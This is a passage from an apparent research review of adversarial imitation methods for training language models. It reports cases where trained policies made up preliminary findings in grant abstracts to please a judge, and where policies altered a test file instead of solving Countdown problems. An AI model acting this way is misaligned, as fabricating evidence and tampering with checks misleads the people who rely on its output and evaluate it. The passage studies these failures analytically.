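Even text that deeply resembles an expert's may not be as good. In Bou and colleagues' last experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. People with or working towards a biomedical doctorate compared each abstract with the real one and mistook the real one for the machine's 55 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent before training. The policy's later abstracts built their hypotheses on preliminary findings. Real applicants have such findings, but the policy had only a title, so it made them up. The judge could not check whether a finding existed and rewarded text that read as if it did. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy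 and the judge real results.

### How good the reference answers have to be

For a mathematical question, a near-optimal demonstrator answers correctly, and these studies mostly ensured that the reference answers were correct. Cai and colleagues took their Countdown answers from GPT-5 and dropped every problem it failed to solve. Bou and colleagues took their reference solutions from GPT-5.5 and kept only those that passed a program's checks. If the reference answers are always correct, matching them does not limit accuracy.

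If the references contain errors, RARO's critic has the same fault as GAIL's discriminator. It is rewarded for identifying the demonstrator's answer, which is the better answer only while the demonstrator outperforms the policy. Suppose that 10 per cent of reference answers are wrong, that the policy's errors are independent of the reference errors, and that the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones but cannot detect any other difference between them. Then only pairs with exactly one right answer help it identify the demonstrator's.

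| Policy's accuracy | Pairs where only the reference is right | Pairs where only the policy is right | Critic's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | the right answer |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | tie |
| 95% | 4.5% | 9.5% | the wrong answer |

When the policy's accuracy is between about 88 and 92 per cent, the critic's optimal output is a tie for every such pair, and above that range it rewards the policy for mistakes. R-AIRL's labels would resist this effect because they count a correct answer as good whenever it agrees with the reference, which here happens 90 per cent of the time however accurate the policy becomes. VARL would also resist it if its verifier is sound. Without a verifier, none of these methods would detect an error that all the references share.

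For poems, the corresponding limit is a win rate of 50 per cent, where a reader can't tell the policy's poems from the published ones. RARO's win rate is only 25 per cent, so the quality of the references does not yet limit it.

The Countdown experiment by Damani and colleagues comes closest to testing adversarial imitation with bad references. The policy could pass by altering the test file instead of solving the problem, and 10 per cent of the demonstrations did this. Policies trained on this faulty verifier after supervised fine-tuning altered the file more than 96 per cent of the time. VARL did so about 1 per cent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to classify it as the policy's output. That would explain a fall to 10 per cent, the share in the demonstrations, but not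 to 1 per cent, because an ideal discriminator would have rewarded tampering below the demonstrators' rate. Perhaps tampering fell further because the policy's way of doing it looked different from the demonstrator's.

All the methods in that comparison used the same contaminated demonstrations, so the comparison does not show how much harm the contamination did. Kim and colleagues deliberately made their language-model demonstrators ignorant, but they never trained a policy on the resulting reward. None of the main experiments in these papers replaces 5, 20 and then 50 per cent of the reference answers with wrong ones, though doing so on Countdown would take little compute.

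### Demonstrations or preferences

The usual alternative is to train on people's preferences between answers. Cai and colleagues object that preferences are slow and expensive to collect, while many fields already have good answers, such as the highly upvoted ones on the question site Stack Exchange. *Inverse-RLignment* adds that extrapolating a reward learned from demonstrations can produce a policy that does better than the demonstrator.

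The point about cost is sound for anyone who already has the answers, but the quality of the answers in this example comes from upvotes, which are themselves human preferences. Damani and colleagues similarly took their human stories from Reddit and kept those with high scores, and the grant abstracts came from proposals that reviewers had chosen to fund. A discriminator trained on such data benefits from judgements that people have already made. Without that selection, the language model would learn to imitate the average answer on the internet.

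The case for extrapolation beyond the demonstrator is weaker. *Inverse-RLignment* cites Brown and colleagues, whose methods needed rankings to achieve it. A discriminator that penalizes every difference from the references cannot show which differences are improvements, whereas a person comparing the policy's answer with a reference can prefer the policy's.

None of these studies compares using demonstrations with spending the same effort on human preferences. The closest is the story experiment by Damani and colleagues, where the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with one written by a person. Training on these comparisons alone gave the highest win rate, but more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human-written stories. Training with the discriminator alone kept the stories varied but hardly improved them. Training with both signals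 raised the win rate from 2 to 22 per cent, slightly below the rate for comparisons alone, and kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to that of human writers.
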